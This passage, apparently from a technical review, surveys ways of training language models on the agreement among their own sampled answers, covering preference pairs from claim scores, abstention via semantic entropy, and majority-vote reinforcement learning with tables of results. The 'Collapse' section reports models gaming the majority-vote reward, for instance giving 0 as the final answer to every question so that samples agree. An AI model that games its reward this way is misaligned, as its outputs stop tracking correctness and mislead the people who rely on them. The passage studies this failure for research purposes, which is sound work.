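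Comparing every two answers produces many pairs from few prompts. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten answers give 45. For $m$ prompts, the total is

$$m \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - k$$

where $k$ is the number of pairs with equal scores, which Tian and colleagues left out. They had biographies of 296 people for training, with ten answers each, and 900 medical questions with six answers each. That gives at most 13,320 pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine.

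The score measures how well the 20 new answers agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the claim, a flaw that doesn't show up in the averages. Suppose a biography gives a birth year of 1871, and 19 of the 20 new answers say 1867. The claim scores 0.95 even though the model nearly always contradicts it. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, point out that the recipe ignores the claims at this stage and scores only the questions. Scoring the claim by the share of new answers that match it would give 0.05 or less here, and would need no more samples.

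A false answer that the model gives every time scores 1.00 under either rule. If one biography repeats a popular myth and another instead includes a true but less familiar fact that scores 0.70, the preference pair can favour the biography with the myth. If every sampled biography repeats the myth, it doesn't affect their ranking, so the pairs provide little training signal to remove it.

### Dropping doubtful claims, and saying less

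Suppose an answer makes three claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Its average is 0.75, while the same answer without the third claim averages 0.925, so the shorter version becomes the preferred answer in the pair. Training on this pair teaches the model to leave out the doubtful claim, as intended.

Averaging also favours answers that make fewer claims. Leaving out the second claim as well raises the average to 0.95, although that claim was probably true. Any claim that scores below the average of the others lowers the answer's score, however reliable the claim is.

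If each score is the chance that the claim is true, the expected numbers of true and false claims are:

| Answer | Average score | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Without the doubtful one | 0.925 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Only the surest one | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Removing the doubtful claim gives up 0.4 true claims to avoid 0.6 false ones, which many users would accept. Removing the next one gives up 0.9 true claims to avoid 0.1 false ones. Both cuts raise the average, so a developer has to check how many claims a trained model's answers still contain, as well as what share of them are true.

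### Results on 7B models

Tian and colleagues tested the recipe on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open models from Meta. For comparison, they also built pairs using FActScore, which automatically checks each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average numbers of correct and wrong facts per answer. "Before" means the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the task but before training on the pairs.

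| Model and task | Before: correct / wrong | Agreement scores: correct / wrong | Wikipedia scores: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

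Training on agreement scores cut the wrong facts in Llama-2's biographies by 60% and the correct facts by 7%. Training on Wikipedia scores cut wrong facts slightly more and increased correct facts by 40%. In Llama-1's biographies, agreement training cut wrong facts by 76% and correct facts by 23%. Both agreement results fit the arithmetic above, because the models became more accurate partly by stating fewer facts.

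Agreement scores helped much less on medical questions. Llama-1 stated more correct facts but also more wrong ones, and the share that was correct rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. The generated questions may be part of the reason. One of the examples that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 to imitate turns a claim about breast cancer into a yes-or-no question that contains the claim. The largest group of answers to such a question will include at least half of them, even if the model guesses.

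The biographies improved after training but still contained errors. Before training, a sample from Llama-1 gave the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani's birthplace as Mumbai; after agreement training, a sample correctly gave it as Aden, in Yemen. Another biography written after training gave the film director Greta Gerwig's year and place of birth correctly, but dated her 2017 film *Lady Bird* to 2012. Tian and colleagues also noticed that answers became somewhat terser, with simpler sentences and less storytelling.

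Llama-1 wrote the training answers for Llama-2 and also supplied the 20 answers to each question. The agreement results for Llama-2 therefore show that agreement among one model's answers can be used to improve a related model, but not that Llama-2 improved by checking itself.

Tian and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through post-training. Training with agreement scores raised the number of correct facts in its biographies from 19.03 to 20.91 and lowered the number of wrong facts from 6.41 to 4.84. On medical questions, wrong facts again rose slightly, from 5.50 to 5.69.

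#### The human check

FActScore ranked the pairs for the Wikipedia version and also counted the correct and wrong facts in these tests, so that version could have learned to score higher on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to fact-check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia articles. The share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical questions, so the model had become more accurate. The medical gain was smaller than the one FActScore had measured, from 53% to 81%.

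The human check covered only the model trained on Wikipedia scores, so the gains from agreement scores were measured only with FActScore. However, FActScore was not used to choose the agreement-based pairs, so training on them could not have taught the model to exploit FActScore's mistakes.

#### Simple matching beat a model judge

Step 4 requires a way to decide which answers match. Tian and colleagues tried both GPT-3.5 and a rule that counts two answers as the same if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". With 12 answers per question, the word rule led to biographies that were 84.0% correct, compared with 79.4% for GPT-3.5. For medical questions, the difference was only half a percentage point.

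This is surprising, since a language model should recognise paraphrases that a word rule misses. Tian and colleagues suggest that the word rule always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little. A constant bias shifts all the scores together and mostly preserves their order, but errors in both directions change which answer scores higher. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the result might reverse with a current model as judge.

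They also tried using entropy instead of the share in the largest group. With the word rule, entropy gave better medical answers but worse biographies. A version that used less compute, skipping the generated questions and resampling only the names and other entities in the text, produced biographies that were 69.3% correct.

### Asking the model to judge its own claims

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asks the model whether each of its claims is true, instead of measuring agreement. A claim's score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". The method then averages the scores, ranks the answers and trains with DPO, much as the agreement-based methods do.

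The untrained judge was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used about 50,000 questions from Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of multiple-choice tests, and marked the model's answers against known correct ones. This version therefore uses outside labels, although they can come from a different subject than the one the model is then trained on.

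The table gives their results for biographies written by Llama-2 7B, including a rerun of Tian and colleagues' recipe. "Accuracy" is FActScore's estimate of the share of correct facts.

| Source of the pairs | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| Agreement scores | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| The model's own judgment | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning the judge | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

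In this rerun, agreement training made the model state 43% more correct facts and 28% more wrong ones, so the length incentive in the averages doesn't always decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason their results differ from Tian and colleagues' is that they used far fewer training prompts. Training with the untuned judge gave the same accuracy as agreement training but shorter biographies. Only the judge tuned on correct answers did clearly better.

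Zhang and colleagues also tried an agreement rule for short answers, which prefers every answer in the largest group of equivalent answers over every answer outside it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the rule lowered Llama-2's share of truthful answers from 50.4% to 44.4%, while the tuned judge raised it to 55.1%. Part of the drop probably comes from fewer refusals, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the share of informative answers rose from 88% to 98%. Still, one would expect the rule to reduce truthfulness when the largest group often repeats the misconception. The older LLaMA 7B improved slightly, from 30.4% to 33.3%.

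### Adding up claims instead of averaging them

Scoring 20 short answers for every claim takes a lot of computation. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues estimate that $m$ answers with $f$ claims each require about $2mf$ calls to GPT-3.5 and $20mf$ short answers from the model in training. For ten answers with 20 claims each, that is about 400 calls and 4,000 short answers per prompt.

Their own method uses only the original answers. They sample 30 answers to a prompt and treat every sentence as one claim. A small embedding model turns the sentences into lists of numbers, which they use to group sentences with similar meanings. A sentence scores +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone, and an answer's score is the sum of its sentence scores. Each prompt yields one preference pair, with the highest-scoring answer preferred over the lowest-scoring one.

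Summing the scores creates a different incentive from averaging them. If all three claims in the earlier example recur somewhere in the 30 answers, the full answer scores 3 and the version without the doubtful claim scores 2, so the longer answer is preferred. A model will therefore learn to say more if most of its claims recur, and less if most do not.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini (about 4 billion parameters) on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Their results fit this pattern. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and number of claims.

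| Model and test | Accuracy | Claims per answer | Implied correct claims | Implied wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 121 → 144 | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 61 → 68 | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 90 → 71 | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 88 → 67 | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

Phi-3 had many more claims that stood alone, and after training it made about 20–25% fewer claims. Llama 3 made more claims after training, so its number of wrong claims per answer rose slightly even though its accuracy improved. On average, accuracy was about two points higher than with FactAlign, a method that trains on facts checked against Wikipedia, though FactAlign did better for Llama 3 on LongFact.

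The grouping is a weak point because sentences that differ only in a date or a name have similar embeddings. "She was born in 1867" and "She was born in 1871" may end up in one group and count as support for each other. The threshold of two matches in 30 answers is also very low, since a model that gives the same wrong date 10% of the time will repeat it in about three of them.

### Majority answers in mathematics

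A math problem usually has one final answer, so sampled solutions can be compared without extracting claims or using a judge. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight solutions to each problem, counted how many reached each answer, and paired a solution that reached the most common answer against one that reached the least common.

They also made the loss depend on the size of the majority. Each pair has a weight

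$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

where $V$ is the number of solutions that share the answer and $k$ is the total number sampled. If six of eight solutions agree and the rejected answer appears once, the weight is 5/8. A tie has a weight of zero and drops out. A further term directly raises the probability of the preferred solution, because DPO alone can widen the gap while making both solutions less likely.

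After one round of training, Prasad and colleagues built new pairs with the trained model and trained again. The table gives the accuracy of single answers by Llama 3 8B, starting from the pretrained model.

| Source of the pairs | Rounds | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Scores from a separate reward model | 2 | 50.1% | 18.1% |
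| Agreement | 1 | 61.0% | 17.4% |
| Agreement | 2 | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Known correct answers | 2 | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Training on agreement came within one percentage point of training on known correct answers. The gap between agreement and Wikipedia scores was much larger for biographies, because a model can learn a false fact and repeat it across samples. Calculations can go wrong in many ways, so wrong solutions rarely end in the same number. Prasad and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between agreement and correctness, 0.80 for the school problems and 0.68 for the competition problems.

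The weights helped too. Without them, a narrow majority counted as much as a unanimous one, and the first-round results were one to three points lower, at 58.5% and 15.9%.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the share of solutions that had to agree before a problem could enter the training set. The second column below is the accuracy of the preferred solutions minus that of the rejected ones, both measured against the known answers to MATH.

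| Minimum agreement | Difference in accuracy | Pairs | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

A higher threshold gives cleaner but fewer pairs. At 70%, only 700 pairs remained, probably too few, and nearly all the benefit of training disappeared. The problems that pass a threshold are also the ones that were already easier for the model. Only about a quarter of the original competition problems produced a clear majority, so the model wrote more problems, which Prasad and colleagues also filtered by agreement.

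### Training the model to decline

A pair can only teach a model to choose between the answers it has sampled. If all ten are guesses, the best of them is still a guess. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used agreement to train abstention instead:

1. Have the model answer each question once at a temperature of 0.1.
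2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, replace the answer with "I don't know the answer." Otherwise keep it.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the resulting answers.

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs. It avoids the incentive to say less within an answer, because the model either answers in full or declines openly. But self-consistent errors have zero entropy, so step 3 keeps them and step 4 trains the model to repeat them.

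Tjandra and colleagues measured the result with a distance between the trained model and a perfect one. For $D$ questions, of which the model answers $C$ correctly and $I$ incorrectly, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

This measure is 0 for a model that answers everything correctly, 1 for one that answers everything wrongly, and about 0.71 for one that always declines. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 questions, it is 0.30 when the model always answers, 0.27 when seven of ten samples must agree, and 0.32 when all ten must agree. A fairly lenient threshold therefore scores best, and a developer who considers wrong answers very harmful would need a different measure.

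The results for Llama 3 8B were modest. For sentence-length answers to familiar kinds of question, the distance fell from 0.380 to 0.364 when Llama 3 70B grouped the samples, but rose to 0.411 when a small entailment model grouped them. For answers of a few words, it fell from 0.467 to 0.428. The paper's main figure, a reduction of up to 30.1%, is relative to an older method that measures entropy on exact wording and had made the model much worse, with a distance of 0.521.

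Tjandra and colleagues also needed labeled data (questions with known answers) to choose the threshold. They trained models at nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, the lowest makes the model decline to answer whenever a single sample differs, and the highest only when all ten differ from one another.

### Conflicts between long and short answers

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often mention objects that aren't there. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* that the same model would frequently say such an object was absent when asked about it directly. For example, LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mentioned a potted plant when describing a picture of a living room, then answered "no" when asked whether there was one.

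Han and colleagues used these contradictions to build preference pairs. The model writes three captions for an image, then answers a short question about each object that a caption mentions, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" In each pair of captions, the one with fewer "no" answers is preferred, and pairs with equal counts are discarded.

This comparison has an advantage over repeated sampling because one of the two statements is more trustworthy. In a manual check of 100 short questions, LLaVA's "no" was right 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes such as colour, and 77% for relations such as position. Each short question also makes the model consult the image again. A model recalling a birth date has no such evidence to consult, so success with images is only weak evidence that the method would work for facts learned in training.

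Training cut the share of LLaVA-v1.5's captions that contained invented content from 36.4% to 10.3%. The captions still mentioned 50.2% of the objects actually present, down slightly from 51.0%.

Counting "no" answers favours captions that mention fewer things. When Han and colleagues required the preferred caption to make at least as many claims as the rejected one, the number of pairs fell by 53%. The model trained on these pairs mentioned 57.8% of the objects present, but 25.9% of its captions contained invented content. They kept the original rule, without this requirement. They also tried dividing the number of "no" answers by the number of claims, which penalises long captions less. In a test with caption data only, 14.6% of captions contained invented content with this method, against 12.5% with the plain count.

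Training reduced the rate from 49.5% to 32.4% for LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 26.6% to 25.2% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

These six groups all trained models with between about 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the recipes work on the largest models. Zhang and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more, because they judge their own claims better. But Tan and colleagues found a growing share of self-consistent errors in larger models, which suggests that training on agreement scores would help those models less, since it could correct fewer of their errors.

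### Choices in building the pairs

Tian and colleagues used every pair with unequal scores, but some small differences are noise. With 20 answers per question, chance alone shifts the average of the three claims in the earlier example by about 0.05, and the gap between two such answers by about 0.065. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) required a gap of more than 0.1 and kept only the pair with the largest gap for each prompt. Their scores came from web searches, but agreement scores need the same precaution. Answers with fewer claims need a larger gap, because less of the noise averages out.

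Weighting pairs by the gap, as Prasad and colleagues did, is an alternative that discards less data. A developer can also combine the two.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the rejected answer's. They found that without such a rule, DPO trains the model to write much shorter answers, because the more accurate answers tend to be shorter.

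This rule would exclude a pair in which one answer simply leaves out a third of the other. It keeps pairs in which a surer claim replaces a doubtful one, and these are better training examples. But a surer claim can also be vaguer. "She was born in the nineteenth century" will get a higher agreement score than "She was born in 1867", though the two sentences are about equally long. Even with length matching, it is therefore still necessary to count how many specific, correct facts the trained model gives.

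A prompt whose answers all have the same score yields no preference pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues likewise removed any prompt without a pair that met their conditions, which left about 3,700 pairs from 4,000 prompts. If a discarded prompt's scores are all low, the model can't answer reliably, and the prompt could serve as an example of when to abstain. If the scores are all high, the answers may be correct or may all repeat the same error.

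Reinforcement learning has the same gap. *DEEPO* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, gives a model extra help when its semantic entropy is high, but the paper acknowledges that a consistently wrong model never receives this help. Filling the gap takes outside information, such as the true-or-false labels that *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds to DPO.

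Tian and colleagues scored their answers once and trained on fixed pairs. This takes less compute than rescoring during training, and the trained model can't influence the scores. But the pairs reflect the model's errors before training, so they become less relevant as it changes.

Prasad and colleagues rebuilt their pairs after the first round, and a second round on the new pairs added 2.9 points on school problems and 2.4 on competition problems. A third round added less than one point. The model's answers agreed with each other more after each round, so they raised the minimum agreement from 50% to 70% for school problems and to 60% for competition problems. They had trouble finding answers to reject, so they drew eight more solutions at a temperature of 1.2 to get enough variety.

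Rising agreement makes refreshed scores harder to interpret. Some of the increase came from better answers, but preference training also reduces variety, and these pairs reward the majority answer. In the second round, single answers became more accurate, but the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers fell slightly, from 71.5% to 71.1% on school problems and from 25.7% to 24.6% on competition problems. The model had become more likely to give its most common answer on the first attempt, but that answer was not correct any more often. Reinforcement learning refreshes scores more often, recomputing the reward throughout training.

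## Rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program scores new answers from the model at every training step, so the rewards change as the model does. Nearly all experiments that reward agreement this way use mathematics problems with short final answers, which a program can compare without a judge. It is much less clear whether their results hold for factual questions.

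### The majority-vote reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a widely used version called test-time reinforcement learning. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of questions without known answers, and sample a group of solutions to each.
2. Find the most common final answer in each group.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
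4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each solution's reward. The difference is the solution's advantage.
5. Update the model to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose five of eight solutions end in 42, two in 40 and one in 7. The mean reward is 0.625, so solutions ending in 42 have an advantage of 0.375 and the others have −0.625. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for such training, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight solutions agree, they all earn the full reward, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The model can therefore unlearn a self-consistent error only through updates from other questions.

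For $B$ questions with $n$ solutions each, the update points in the direction

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of solution $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change to the model's parameters that raises the solution's probability fastest.

An agreement reward can also be graded, with each solution earning the share of its group that has the same answer. If ten solutions split 7, 2 and 1 between three answers, the rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whereas a majority vote gives 1, 0 and 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority vote for discarding information about the minority answers, since one of them is sometimes correct. With answer probabilities $p_i$, the expected graded reward is $\sum_i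 p_i^2$, which is highest when one answer has all the probability. Semantic entropy is then zero, so rewarding agreement and rewarding low semantic entropy both push a model towards always giving the same answer. Another reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, without comparing answers.

### Gains in mathematics

"Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 solutions from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After training, even single solutions were right more often than the majority vote had been before.

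Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, ran the method on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with training on the correct answers to the same test questions:

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Correct answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

Zuo and colleagues had reported that training on majority votes works nearly as well as training on correct answers. The gap here is much larger, about 41 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems. Part of it probably arises because a model trained on a test's correct answers can memorise them.

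Majority votes can give useful rewards even when the majority is wrong. Suppose three of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other five give different wrong answers. The three are wrongly rewarded, but the five correctly get nothing, which Zuo and colleagues call a lucky hit.

### The argument from a single question

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a majority-vote reward must eventually fail on any question where the model initially gives the highest probability to a wrong answer. Their proposition states that maximising the reward on a question drives the probability of the initially most probable answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

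The cause is a feedback loop. With two possible answers and eleven samples, as in the earlier voting example, a favourite with a probability of 60% wins the majority vote about 75% of the time, so most updates make it more likely. When its probability reaches 70%, it wins 92% of the time, and at 80% it wins 99% of the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a sharpening of the initial distribution.

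Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but a small penalty barely helps. The formula behind DPO implies that the best model under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the initial model's most common answer were wrong and had a probability of 40%, that probability would rise above 99.9%.

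According to this argument, agreement training can make a model give its most likely answers more reliably, but it can't identify which of those answers are wrong. The gains on MATH-500 are larger than greater reliability alone would explain, so the argument is incomplete. It treats every question separately, while a real update changes parameters that all the questions share.

### Collapse

Shared parameters can also make the outcome worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that long training on majority votes could suddenly raise the reward while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The model had learned to produce answers that agreed, whether or not they were right.

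*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on science problems. By step 846, the model's samples ended in the answer 0 regardless of the question, so they agreed and earned the full reward. The paper prints two cases, one asking how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration and the other asking for the top speed of a wheel. In both, the model worked out the correct result, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, and then gave 0 as its final answer.

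The single-question argument doesn't predict this fixed reply. It predicts a different answer for each question, and 0 was surely not the model's most likely answer to the sugar problem at the start of training. A fixed reply is a better strategy because it earns the reward on every question, including those the model can't solve. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had described this shortcut a year earlier as a way to exploit a majority vote.

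*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Models trained on majority votes inserted a wrong but consistent final answer, while their reasoning stayed mostly intact. Their scores on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed after the collapse. Rewards for low entropy or high certainty damaged the models differently, by concentrating their probability on a small set of tokens.

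Some models did not improve even at first. Rahman and colleagues found that, of the models they tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved when rewarded for matching the majority vote. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Using self-certainty as the reward eventually failed in every setting.

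### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues, writing in October 2026, explain why training on majority votes often works even though the majority is sometimes wrong. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 0.4% of the change in how two Qwen3 models answered a question came from that question's own contribution to the update, and the rest came from other questions. In the first batch of 256 questions, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 76, yet the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

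A wrong vote on one question therefore has little effect alone. What matters is whether the errors from many wrong votes add up. To measure this, the paper splits the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that correct answers would have produced from the same solutions. The number $\beta$, unrelated to the penalty weight above, measures shrinkage, the share of the true update that is missing. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so the model improves more slowly but in the right direction. $E_\perp$ is misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the true one. Its relative size is $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert$, and

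$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the share of the $B$ questions on which the majority is wrong.
- $s_e$ is the typical size of the error from one such question, and $s_g$ is the typical size of one question's contribution to the true update.
- $\rho_e$ measures how well the errors of different questions align, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true contributions.

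Someone who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, while 100 steps in one direction lead 100 steps away. In the same way, unrelated errors grow only with the square root of the batch size, while contributions that share a direction grow in proportion to it. If $\rho_e$ is zero and $\rho_g$ is not, misdirection disappears in a large enough batch, however often the majority is wrong. If the errors share a direction, $R$ approaches a floor that no batch size removes:

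$$R \;\to\; \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

The table gives the angle between the majority-vote update and the true one, assuming that the majority is wrong on 30% of questions, errors and true contributions have the same typical size, $\rho_g$ is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.08$) |
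|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20.0° | 29.7° |
| 256 | 12.5° | 30.5° |
| 2,560 | 4.3° | 30.9° |
| No limit | 0° | 31.0° |

With shared errors, the floor is $0.3 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.6$, which corresponds to 31°. A larger batch doesn't lower this floor, although the majority is wrong equally often in both columns.

#### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even two updates from correct answers point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions. To measure this difference, the researchers first split the questions in half and calculated the cosine between the updates from the two halves, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Then they replaced the correct answers in one half with majority votes and calculated the cosine again. The last column estimates the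 cosine without the noise from the choice of questions.

| Model | Correct answers in both halves | Majority votes in one half | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Majority votes agreed with correct answers about as well as correct answers agreed with each other. Sampling error can push the estimates in the last column above 1. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, where the true value could be as low as 0.92, an angle of about 23°.

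In another test, the researchers took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B's solutions and flipped some of them. They either picked which rewards to flip at random or followed one rule for all questions, withholding the reward from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
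| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Again, 1 means the same direction as the true update. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the expected update by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction, so a 30% rate leaves 40% of its length. At the same error rate, the length rule pointed the update slightly away from the correct direction, so the structure of the errors mattered far more than their number.

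This also counts against the softer agreement rewards. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its frequency favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is already right. In the same test, a reward that is equivalent on average had a cosine of 0.96 (an angle of 16°), compared with 0.997 for the majority vote and 0.90 for a reward based on self-certainty.

#### Correct answers still did better

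Rewarding agreement with the majority vote improved the model less than rewarding correct answers, even though each training step pointed in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each reward, on problems separate from MATH-500. The accuracy of single solutions on MATH-500 rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with the majority-vote reward and 26.2 with the correct-answer reward. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward, and to 84.5% with the correct-answer reward.

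So most of the gain from training on majority votes came from making the model give its most common answer more often. But of the 66 hardest problems on which the initial majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. The model never trained on those problems, so the improvement came from training on other problems.

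It isn't clear why correct answers did better. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap, so noise within a batch is an unlikely cause. But the errors in successive updates tended slightly toward the same direction and accumulated a little faster than a random walk. The training runs were short and used a single model, and Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

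These results are compatible with the collapse on science problems. Qwen3-4B trained for 20 steps of 256 questions, or about 5,000 questions from a set of 29,000, so it had little time to learn a shortcut. With the standard batch of 64 questions and the 1,024 questions that Rahman and colleagues used, a model trains on each question about 53 times by step 846. Answering 0 to every question is also a very clear example of a shared error. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues report that small sets of questions prevent collapse. Perhaps the model soon gives the same answer every time to each of a few questions, which makes the advantages zero and stops training.

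### How early a question locks in

A model that trains on the same questions for many steps tends to settle on one answer to each. To study when this happens, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional subjects, and had them answer with a single letter. A question counted as locked in once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that lasted 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none of their answers later changed.

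The initial favourite doesn't always win. If two answers start out almost equally likely, a few chance votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the feedback loop then works in its favour. In the simplest version of the theory, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the logarithms of the two probabilities, $\eta$ is the size of a training step and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise of the votes. In simulations of one question with ten options, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter would halve $\sqrt{\eta}$ and lower the runner-up's chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the outcome depend less on luck, but they help the initial favourite whether it is right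 or wrong.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering one answer's probability also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to simulate how the answers would compete. The simulation predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when 64 questions shared the parameters. A developer could use such predictions to find and leave out questions whose outcome is close to chance, but the predictions don't show which of the two answers is true.

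### Exploration and other safeguards

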